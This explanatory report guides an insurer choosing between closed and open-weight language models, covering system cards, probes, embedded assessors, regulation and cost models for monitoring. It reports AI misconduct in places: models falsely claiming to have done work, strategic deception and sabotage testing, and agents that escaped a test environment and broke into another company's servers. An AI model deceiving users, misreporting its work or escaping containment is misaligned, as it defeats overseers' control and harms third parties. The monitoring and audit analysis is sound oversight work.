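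OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covers a problem closer to the insurer's concerns: deceptive answers, including claims to have done work that the model had not done. In a sample representing real ChatGPT conversations, a monitor that read the model's hidden reasoning flagged 2.1% of its answers as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for the earlier o3. These figures help compare the two OpenAI models, but the insurer cannot apply them to its claims work, because ChatGPT users ask for quite different things.

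Cards also include some results from outsiders. In July 2026, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release versions. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all assessors, whatever they found, and some declined payment.

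The insurer can use a system card to choose its own tests. If the card reports that the model sometimes claims to have used a tool when it hasn't, the insurer can check its logs for that. If the card doesn't mention the model favouring a repair firm, that gives the insurer no reassurance, because the vendor had no reason to test for it.

### Probes that vendors run on their own models

Anthropic and Google have both published accounts of probes they developed for their own closed models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping people from extracting dangerous information, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A classifier that needs little computation screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations and combined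 them with classifiers that read the text. The full system used a fortieth of the computation of their single large classifier, and it refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks often failed on long texts when they had been trained on short ones. One cause is that averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a short harmful passage. The researchers designed probes that give more weight to the highest-scoring tokens, but they also had to train them on varied conversations before they worked well in general. Pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text gave the best accuracy for the computation used. Google used these findings in the probes it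 runs on Gemini.

That result also matters for an insurer that builds its own probe. If the insurer trains the probe on one-page letters and uses it on files with a policy, an estimate and ten emails, the probe may miss the kind of problem it caught in testing.

Customers of closed models benefit from these probes without doing any work. Better detection means fewer mistaken refusals. At a rate of 0.05%, about five of an insurer's 10,000 monthly claims would be wrongly refused, and probably fewer because household claims seldom resemble weapons research. But vendors choose which behaviour to detect, and their probes target users who might do serious harm to other people. The insurer is worried about invented clauses, biased payments and faked price checks, and a probe for cyberattacks would not flag a fraudster's letter about a burst pipe.

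A vendor could extend this to customers through the "de facto white-box" access described earlier, for instance by training a probe on the insurer's labelled claims. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since these systems already run probes at scale. The vendor would have to decide that enough customers wanted the service and that the scores would not help attackers evade detection.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

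Customers can rely on assessors who work inside a vendor, as a middle option between trusting the vendor and inspecting the model themselves. These assessors can examine confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access like that of employees. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but they get less access and more limited rights to publish.

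According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to redact sensitive information in categories it defined in advance, but it also decides which passages fall into those categories.

METR's first major report after the announcement, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much this can reveal and leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than double. In an unpublished version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was slightly under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A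 reader of the public version could not have known how close Anthropic was to its stated limit.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which shows that outside assessment can correct a vendor's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

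METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to report where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it did.

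Brinsa notes that METR, despite its employee-like access, worked from records, test scores and interviews for this assessment, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a question about the speed of research, but an insurer should not assume that an embedded assessor has studied a model's activations.

The terms of access can differ even between METR's reviews of the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact the whole review. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so the absence of redactions does not mean that they had seen more.

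### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, each with its own task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports |
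| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings as the work progresses |

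Of the partners OpenAI chose, only Goodfire, which built Rakuten's filter, mainly studies model internals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally approves of the choice of partners, remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A deployer may benefit if the findings lead to a better model, but it should not expect a full independent report on the model it rents.

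Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

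*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives similar detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, with access to the full reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

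These terms give assessors more freedom than OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required its written approval before publication. They still fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded assessment exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

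Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a flaw early can help attackers. But during the delay, a customer using the model does not know about a fault that the vendor and its assessors know about.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

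Assessors depend partly on employees willing to point them to problems. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the firings, which Chan (2026) sets out in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

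Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and NPR describes him as OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the incident. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three said in a letter that he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

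Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who are unsure exactly what they can disclose may tell assessors less than the rules allow. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees don't mention a document, assessors may not know to request it, and so would have no refusal to report.

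For the insurer, Transluce's pilot is the most relevant of these projects, because it covers released models and cheating is one of its topics. The six-week pilot will end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and OpenAI will then review the report. The insurer should check that the report covers the version it rents, and read the list of refused requests as well as the findings.

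## What regulations and published guidance ask of the deployer

A vendor's tests and outside assessors may satisfy the insurer, but the insurer also has to satisfy regulators and explain refused claims to customers. None of the laws or supervisory guidance described below requires a deployer to read a model's activations. They mostly require testing, records, human oversight and explanations, which a deployer can often provide with a closed model. The strictest rule in favour of open weights comes from researchers, not from these laws or guidance.

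### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

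The Act's list of high-risk uses includes insurance only where a company uses AI to assess risk or set prices for life and health cover. A household claims model is not on the list, so most of the duties would not apply to the insurer, though they would apply to a bank that used the same model to score borrowers.

Under Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the bank as a deployer would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, and check that the data it supplies are relevant. It would also have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell borrowers that it uses the system in decisions about them. The bank could do all of this with black-box access.

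Article 13 also requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of such a system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article mentions weights or activations. The bank could tell a rejected borrower that the model recommended refusal because of missed payments and that a loan officer agreed. Since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, the bank should first check whether the recommendation changes when the missed payments are removed from the file.

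For household claims, data-protection law may matter more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some fully automated decisions, which could include small claims that no clerk reviews. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. It added that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The insurer can find that out through any API by altering the claim and sending it to the model again.

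### What vendors must tell their customers

Article 53 of the Act requires vendors of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build systems on those models. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, its number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Vendors of closed models can therefore comply while keeping the weights and activations private.

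Article 25 goes slightly further for high-risk systems. A company that builds one with someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier on the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". Technical access could in principle include running the company's inspection code on the supplier's servers. But the supplier has to provide only what the company needs to comply with the Act, and the company can probably meet most of its duties without seeing the model's activations.

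The Act exempts some open models from the documentation duty. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. For a model with 27 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that gives:

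6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.4 × 10^24

This is about a quarter of the threshold, so the developer of a model that the insurer could run on one chip might well be exempt, though it would still have to publish a summary of its training data. The insurer could therefore get an open model's weights but less documentation than a closed vendor's customer would.

A closed vendor may also forbid high-risk uses. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that, under draft EU guidance, companies offering language models through an API should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or else take on the heavier duties themselves. A bank that used such a model for credit scoring anyway could break its contract and become the system's legal "provider", with the duties that the vendor had avoided. The bank would have the same duties if it downloaded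 an open model instead, because a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use is also that system's provider.

### US guidance on bank models

Banks have used vendors' statistical models for decades, often without seeing how they work. From 2011 the main American guidance on the subject was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7, which told banks to obtain test results and evidence about a model's design from the vendor. A bank that could not see the code might have to "rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking". Without access to the model's internals, a bank can still change the inputs to see how the output moves (sensitivity analysis) and compare the model with another one (benchmarking).

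On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold "the underlying code, data, or methodology", but still recommend that the bank validate the product, monitor it and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

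Inspection has some value under the new guidance. When it is impractical to assess the theory behind a model, a bank can judge the soundness of its design through "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". An insurer using a closed model could follow this advice by running an open-weight model on the same claims and having clerks study where the two disagree. If it used an open-weight model instead, it could also present results from probes or steering.

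However, the guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank copied the design suggested earlier, in which a language model extracts facts and published rules calculate the payment, neither part would fall under the guidance, so the bank would have to choose its own controls. The OCC announced that the three regulators planned to seek public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

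The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI, following an executive order, and does not imply superhuman ability. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It creates no new requirements, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It lists explainability as one possible factor in rating a system's risk, alongside the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much the system does on its own.

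The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the harm a system could do rather than on its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the insurer should worry most about the small claims it pays without review. With either model, it could reduce that risk by lowering the payment limit or having clerks check a sample.

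Guidance without legal force can still influence inspections. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners already ask banks about AI governance, vendor risk and "kill switches" during routine visits. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. A customer of a closed model can answer the question about kill switches as easily as a company that runs its own model, because the customer can stop sending requests.

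State regulators oversee American insurers. In 2023 the regulators' national association published a model bulletin on AI, which many states have adopted. It advises insurers to investigate their AI suppliers and, where appropriate and available, to negotiate contracts that give them audit rights or copies of independent audit reports. An insurer that can get only a system card from its supplier would have less evidence than the bulletin recommends, although the phrase "where appropriate and available" allows for that.

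### NIST's framework and federal purchasing

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that it could apply to open-weight models and that the US had no enforceable framework specifically for them at the time.

NIST's framework includes "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST recommends that an organisation's model be "explained, validated, and documented". Access to the model's internals could help explain it, but NIST does not prescribe a method. It recognises that organisations may have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability, and lets them decide based on how they will use the model. The insurer could therefore follow the framework with either model if it recorded its reasons. NIST also recommends planning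 for failures in other companies' AI. For the insurer, that could mean keeping enough trained clerks to process claims during an outage.

The federal government's rules for its own use of AI show what evidence one very large deployer accepts. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems, such as those that affect people's access to benefits, before using them. An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must test them another way, such as by querying the service and observing its outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. A companion memorandum on purchasing requires agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor. Open weights can help because an agency can move them to another host.

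An executive order of July 2025 on political bias in language models told the budget office to "avoid requiring disclosure of specific model weights" where practicable. Vendors could instead disclose system prompts, specifications or test results. That December, the budget office told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. These rules make closed models easier for agencies to buy, but they are weak evidence that documents and black-box tests are enough to find a hidden fault, partly because the order was also meant to protect vendors' sensitive technical data.

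### The stricter rule from research

Researchers set a higher standard. In 2024 Alexis Palmer, Noah Smith and Arthur Spirling argued in the title of a comment in *Nature Computational Science* that academic use of proprietary language models "requires explicit justification". In March 2026 Michaelov and colleagues argued that, as a general rule, researchers drawing conclusions about language models should use an open-weight model whenever possible. They said that those who use a closed model should examine how it threatens the study's conclusions, reduce those threats and document the analysis. They also recommended that reviewers treat failure to justify conclusions from a closed model as grounds for rejection.

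They also hold that a researcher should generally not choose a closed model for its reported performance alone. If the same rule applied to businesses, the insurer could not choose the closed model just for its better benchmark score. But the insurer has its own trial on old claims, which is better evidence about its work than a published score.

Michaelov and colleagues give three main reasons for their rule, and each applies to a business to a different extent.

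Model versions change, and the insurer may need an old one to settle a disputed refusal. It would need that version only while customers can still bring disputes, whereas other scientists may want to repeat an experiment decades later. Dated versions, saved answers and a new trial at each upgrade would therefore solve much of the insurer's problem.

*Outsiders cannot separate the model from the rest of the product.* A scientist who credits a language model with good arithmetic may be measuring a hidden calculator. The insurer buys the whole product, so it benefits if a hidden calculator makes its payments more accurate. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate closed systems as complete commercial products if vendors solved the problem of changing versions. This reason matters to the insurer mainly after a failure, when it has to find the faulty part.

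*Providers of closed models withhold information.* Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor needs to know how confident the model is in its first choice. Confidence scores would also help the insurer, but it has other ways to choose which claims a clerk reviews.

Some scientific reasons for openness barely apply to a business. Researchers try to explain why models behave as they do, and others build on their results. But an insurer can profit from accurate payments without understanding how the model produced them or publishing anything about it.

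Michaelov and colleagues also allow closed models for certain scientific purposes, including showing that a task is possible and producing solutions that someone can verify, such as a mathematical proof. This exception could cover much business use. If a closed model extracts the repair cost from an estimate and a clerk checks it against the document, the insurer does not have to trust the model. The exception would not cover small payments that go out unreviewed, because the insurer then relies on the model continuing to behave as it did in the trial. Relying on the model in this way is close to the kind of inference for which Michaelov and colleagues recommend open weights.

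### Duties that come with open weights

Guidance for open-weight models mostly covers what developers should do before release, but it also shows how much work the deployer takes on afterwards.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a November 2024 meeting at which Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 experts to discuss how openness could make AI safer. Most closed models offered through an API come with some safety mechanisms, such as input and output filters. A company that uses an open model has to find or build its own, from tools that often duplicate one another or do not work together. But it fully controls those tools, so a vendor cannot change them with an unexpected update. The paper also points out that testers with access to a model's probability scores can calculate some standard measures of accuracy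 that they cannot get from a text-only API.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) is newer and deals more directly with responsibility. It argues that companies that adapt, host or deploy a model each need their own internal oversight, because the developer's controls do not transfer with the weights. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. Z.ai has a commercial interest in keeping open releases acceptable, but the advice adds to deployers' work.

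For the insurer, running its own copy would involve several new tasks:

- **Retesting after fine-tuning.** Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. The insurer should check that its fine-tuned model still resists instructions hidden in customers' letters.
- **Installing fixes.** A closed vendor can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The insurer would have to notice that a corrected open model was available, test it and replace its own copy.
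- **Monitoring use.** The developer cannot see what happens to a downloaded model, so the insurer must keep its own logs and look for misuse by staff or customers.
- **Checking the source.** Open models often pass through several companies that compress or retrain them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that any one of them could add a harmful behaviour, and that a long supply chain makes it harder to establish who is accountable. The insurer should download the original developer's files where it can.

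An EU transparency rule requires companies that provide systems generating text, images or sound to mark the output as artificial in a way that software can detect. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that these companies had until 2 December 2026 to bring older systems into line. A company that built its own letter-writing system on downloaded weights might also have to add the marking itself.

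Altering a model can also give a company the legal duties of a model developer. Tse and colleagues explain that, under EU rules, this happens when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a rough test of whether the new training takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the 27-billion-parameter model once on 100,000 settled claims of 9,000 tokens each. That is 900 million tokens, compared with the original 15 trillion:

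900 million ÷ 15 trillion = 0.006%

The insurer would be thousands of times below the limit. It would still be responsible for the claims system it had built.

Tse and colleagues come closer than any regulator to requiring access to a model's internals. They argue that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states, because attackers will be able to alter both. Their advice is for developers deciding whether a model is safe to release, so it does not oblige a deployer to inspect the model again. They also recommend that developers disclose whether their safety monitors read a model's full reasoning or only its final answer. An insurer could record the same information about its own monitors.

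The table compares the frameworks from the deployer's point of view.

| Framework | Access to internals | Evidence it accepts | Can a closed model satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Not required | Vendor's documents, logs, human oversight, explanations of decisions | Yes, if the vendor's terms allow the use |
| US bank guidance of April 2026 (excludes generative AI) | Rewarded, but benchmarking is an alternative | Validation, comparison with real outcomes, monitoring | Yes, for the models it covers |
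| OCC framework for examiners | Explainability is one possible risk factor | Controls that match the possible harm | Yes |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Rewarded where it helps to explain the model | Tests, explanations and documented reasons | Yes |
| US federal rules of 2025 for agencies | Not required, and the order on bias discourages demands for weights | Black-box tests, vendor-run tests, model cards | Yes |
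| Michaelov and colleagues' rule for research | Open weights preferred, and internals required for studying mechanisms | Tests on a fixed, identifiable model | Yes for verifiable results, otherwise only with a justification |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Required for developers' audits before release | Tests of altered versions, documentation, monitoring by each company involved | Not applicable, as it covers only open-weight models |

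## Calculating when inspection is worth the lost capability

None of these frameworks settles the choice between the two models. The insurer still has to weigh the open model's extra mistakes against the extra mistakes it could catch through inspection, which it can do by putting a price on each.

### The cost of one claim

The table lists what the insurer needs to know. The values are illustrative, and it would replace them with its own.

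| Symbol | Meaning | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of claims on which the model fails | 1% | 1.5% |
| d | Recall | 60% with a text monitor | 60% with the same monitor, more with a probe |
| f | False-positive rate | 1% | 1% for each detector |
| L | Loss from a failure that nobody catches | $500 | $500 |
| r | Cost of one review by a clerk | $10 | $10 |
| k | Running cost per claim | $0.04 | $0.41 with a probe |
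| v | Value of a correctly settled claim | $30 | $30 |

The running costs are the earlier estimates for 10,000 claims a month, plus two cents a claim for the text monitor. Most of the 41 cents pays for the engineer's time.

Clerks review the failures that the monitoring catches, a share p·d of all claims, and the good claims that it wrongly flags, a share (1 − p)·f. The remaining failures, p(1 − d), go out as wrong payments. If clerks correct every bad recommendation they review, the expected cost of a claim is:

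k + r × [p·d + (1 − p)·f] + L × p(1 − d) − v × [1 − p(1 − d)]

When both models handle the same claims, the insurer only needs to add v to L, and the $500 above already includes it. But v matters separately if one model can handle more claims. If the closed model could settle 2,000 claims that the open one had to leave to clerks, settling them would be worth up to $60,000.

L is the hardest of these to estimate. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) call it the price of error. For medical diagnosis, they multiply the average malpractice payout, about $500,000, by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which they put at 1 in 1,500. That gives $333, though they also describe their estimate as about $1,000. The estimate includes only the cost to the doctor, not the harm to the patient. The insurer could estimate L in the same way. If a bad payment loses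 $270 on average and wastes $30 of good work, and one in ten bad payments leads to a complaint that costs $2,000, then L is $270 + $30 + $200 = $500.

Other published methods differ mainly in how they account for mistakes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for security teams, assumes that staff detect and redo every wrong answer, so the only cost of a mistake is their time. That would be far too optimistic for payments that nobody reviews. *DATUM* (2026), a paper on checking language models' spatial reasoning, adds running costs to the costs of reviews and missed errors, much as the formula above does, and compares the total with the cost of having people review everything.

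### The break-even point

The open model is the better choice when its expected cost is lower. If the insurer leaves out running and review costs, only the missed failures remain, and L cancels:

p_open(1 − d_open) < p_closed(1 − d_closed)

Solving for the open model's recall gives:

d_open > 1 − p_closed(1 − d_closed) ÷ p_open

The closed model fails on 1% of claims and the text monitor catches 60% of those failures, so 0.4% of claims go wrong unnoticed. The open model fails on 1.5%, so the insurer would have to catch more than 73.3% of its failures (1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.5) to do better. For every 100,000 claims, the open model would make 98,500 good recommendations, so a false-positive rate of 1% would also lead to 985 needless reviews.

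A probe does not have to reach 73.3% alone, since the text monitor can check the open model too. Suppose the probe catches a share x of the failures that the text monitor misses. The text monitor's recall d is then the same on both sides and cancels:

p_open(1 − d)(1 − x) < p_closed(1 − d), so x > 1 − p_closed ÷ p_open

Here x must exceed one third. A probe's overall recall is not enough to calculate x, because the probe may catch mostly failures that the text monitor has already flagged. If the two detectors' misses are independent, their combined recall is one minus the product of their miss rates. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) applies this rule to detectors that are only weakly related. Under this rule, a probe with 73% recall, the best rate at a 1% limit in one of the tests of AI agents described earlier, would raise combined recall to 1 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 89.2%. If instead the probe catches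 everything the text monitor catches, combined recall is only 73%.

The next table adds the other costs, for 100,000 claims.

| Design | Missed failures | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, text monitor | 400 | 1,590 | $219,900 |
| Closed model, two text monitors with independent misses | 160 | 2,810 | $114,100 |
| Open model from a host, text monitor | 600 | 1,885 | $322,850 |
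| Open model, text monitor and probe with independent misses | 162 | 3,298 | $154,980 |
| Open model, text monitor and probe with the greatest overlap | 405 | 3,055 | $274,050 |
| Clerks review every claim | 0 | 100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Whether the open model with a probe saves the insurer $65,000 or costs it $54,000 more depends only on how much the failures missed by the probe and the text monitor overlap. Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of detector make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a text monitor could improve a probe's results even when the monitor alone did worse than the probe. Two text monitors read the same words and are more likely to miss the same failures, so the $114,100 in the second row is probably too low. Still, the insurer should try a second text monitor before it accepts a weaker model, because the trial would cost about two cents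 a claim.

When the insurer also includes review and running costs, x has to reach 51% instead of 33%. At a million claims a month, the engineer's time costs a third of a cent per claim, so 40% would be enough. A better text monitor makes the probe harder to justify because it leaves fewer failures for the probe to find. If the monitor caught 90% of failures, even a perfect probe would leave the open model slightly more expensive than the closed one.

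### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose the insurer is worried about a failure that affects 1 claim in 10,000. Then 100,000 claims would include ten failures and 99,990 good recommendations. A probe with 73% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about seven of the ten failures and wrongly flag about 1,000 good recommendations. Clerks would do roughly 137 needless reviews for each failure they found, at a cost of about $1,380 per failure found. If failures affected 1.5% of claims, the same probe would find them for $19 each.

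To see whether alarms are worth answering at all, the insurer can compare the benefit of the real ones with the cost of the false ones:

p·d × (L − r) > (1 − p)·f × r

This rearranges to a minimum ratio of recall to false positives:

d ÷ f > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [r ÷ (L − r)]

The probe's ratio of recall to false-positive rate is 73. At $500 a failure, answering alarms is worthwhile only if that ratio is at least 1.3 when 1.5% of claims fail, or at least 204 when 1 in 10,000 does. The insurer would therefore lose money by answering the probe's alarms at the lower failure rate. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (2023) draws the same condition as a line on a graph of recall against false-positive rate. A detector whose curve never crosses the line is worth no more than having no detector.

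A stricter rule can help. If the insurer reviews a claim only when the text monitor and the probe both flag it, and their false alarms are independent, it gets about ten false alarms and catches four of the ten failures, at about $33 per failure caught. Real false alarms may well coincide, for instance if the word "flood" sets off both detectors. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends requiring both flags when two detectors raise different false alarms, and accepting either flag when they miss different failures. Its test gives only weak support for requiring both flags, because one of the detectors was a hand-written rule that was already perfect on the test. In the same test, the false-positive rate of the detector that used the model's internals roughly doubled each time the researchers changed the kind of text.

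For common failures, a higher false-positive rate may be better than the 1% that researchers often report. On the largest Qwen model, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe caught 73.0% of bad steps at a false-positive rate of 1%, 83.3% at 2% and 93.6% at 5%. If those rates held for claims, moving from 1% to 2% would cost the insurer $74 for each extra failure caught, and moving from 2% to 5% would cost $201. Both are below $500, so the insurer should accept 5%. But at 5%, text monitors beat the probe on two of the three largest agents tested, which weakens the case for the open model.

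The clerks may not have time for every alarm. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that they should then rank alarms by the chance of an error, the amount at stake, whether a reviewer could fix the problem and how long the review would take. An alarm with a 10% chance of being right about a $900 payment should come before one with a 30% chance of being right about a $100 payment. In the paper's benchmark, though, this method and ranking by the chance of an error alone were almost tied on one main measure when reviewers could check 20% of the outputs.

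### What an audit for hidden behaviour is worth

The formula for a single claim does not suit a hidden preference for one repair firm, which the model either has or does not have. Here the insurer is paying for information before it makes a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the value of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it, minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. For an audit that comes to:

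value = chance of a flaw × added chance of finding it × loss avoided − cost of the audit

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the model has a flaw that would cost $10 million, and that open weights raise the chance of finding it by 22.5 percentage points. Before the cost of the audit, the extra access is worth:

0.5% × 22.5% × $10,000,000 = $11,250

That would pay an engineer on $160,000 a year for less than four weeks.

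The 22.5 points are the gap between AuditBench's best tool (58.0%) and plain chat (35.5%). They are only a rough guide because, as explained earlier, the gain did not come from reading activations, and a closed model's customer might get some of it too. The gain also varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In the easiest of the four groups of models it was about 46 points, which would make the access worth $23,200. In the hardest group no tool gained more than 2.1 points, which would make it worth at most $1,050.

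Finding every flaw would save this insurer an average of $50,000 (0.5% × $10 million). Plain chat already provides 35.5% of that saving, so even a perfect inspection tool would be worth at most the remaining $32,250.

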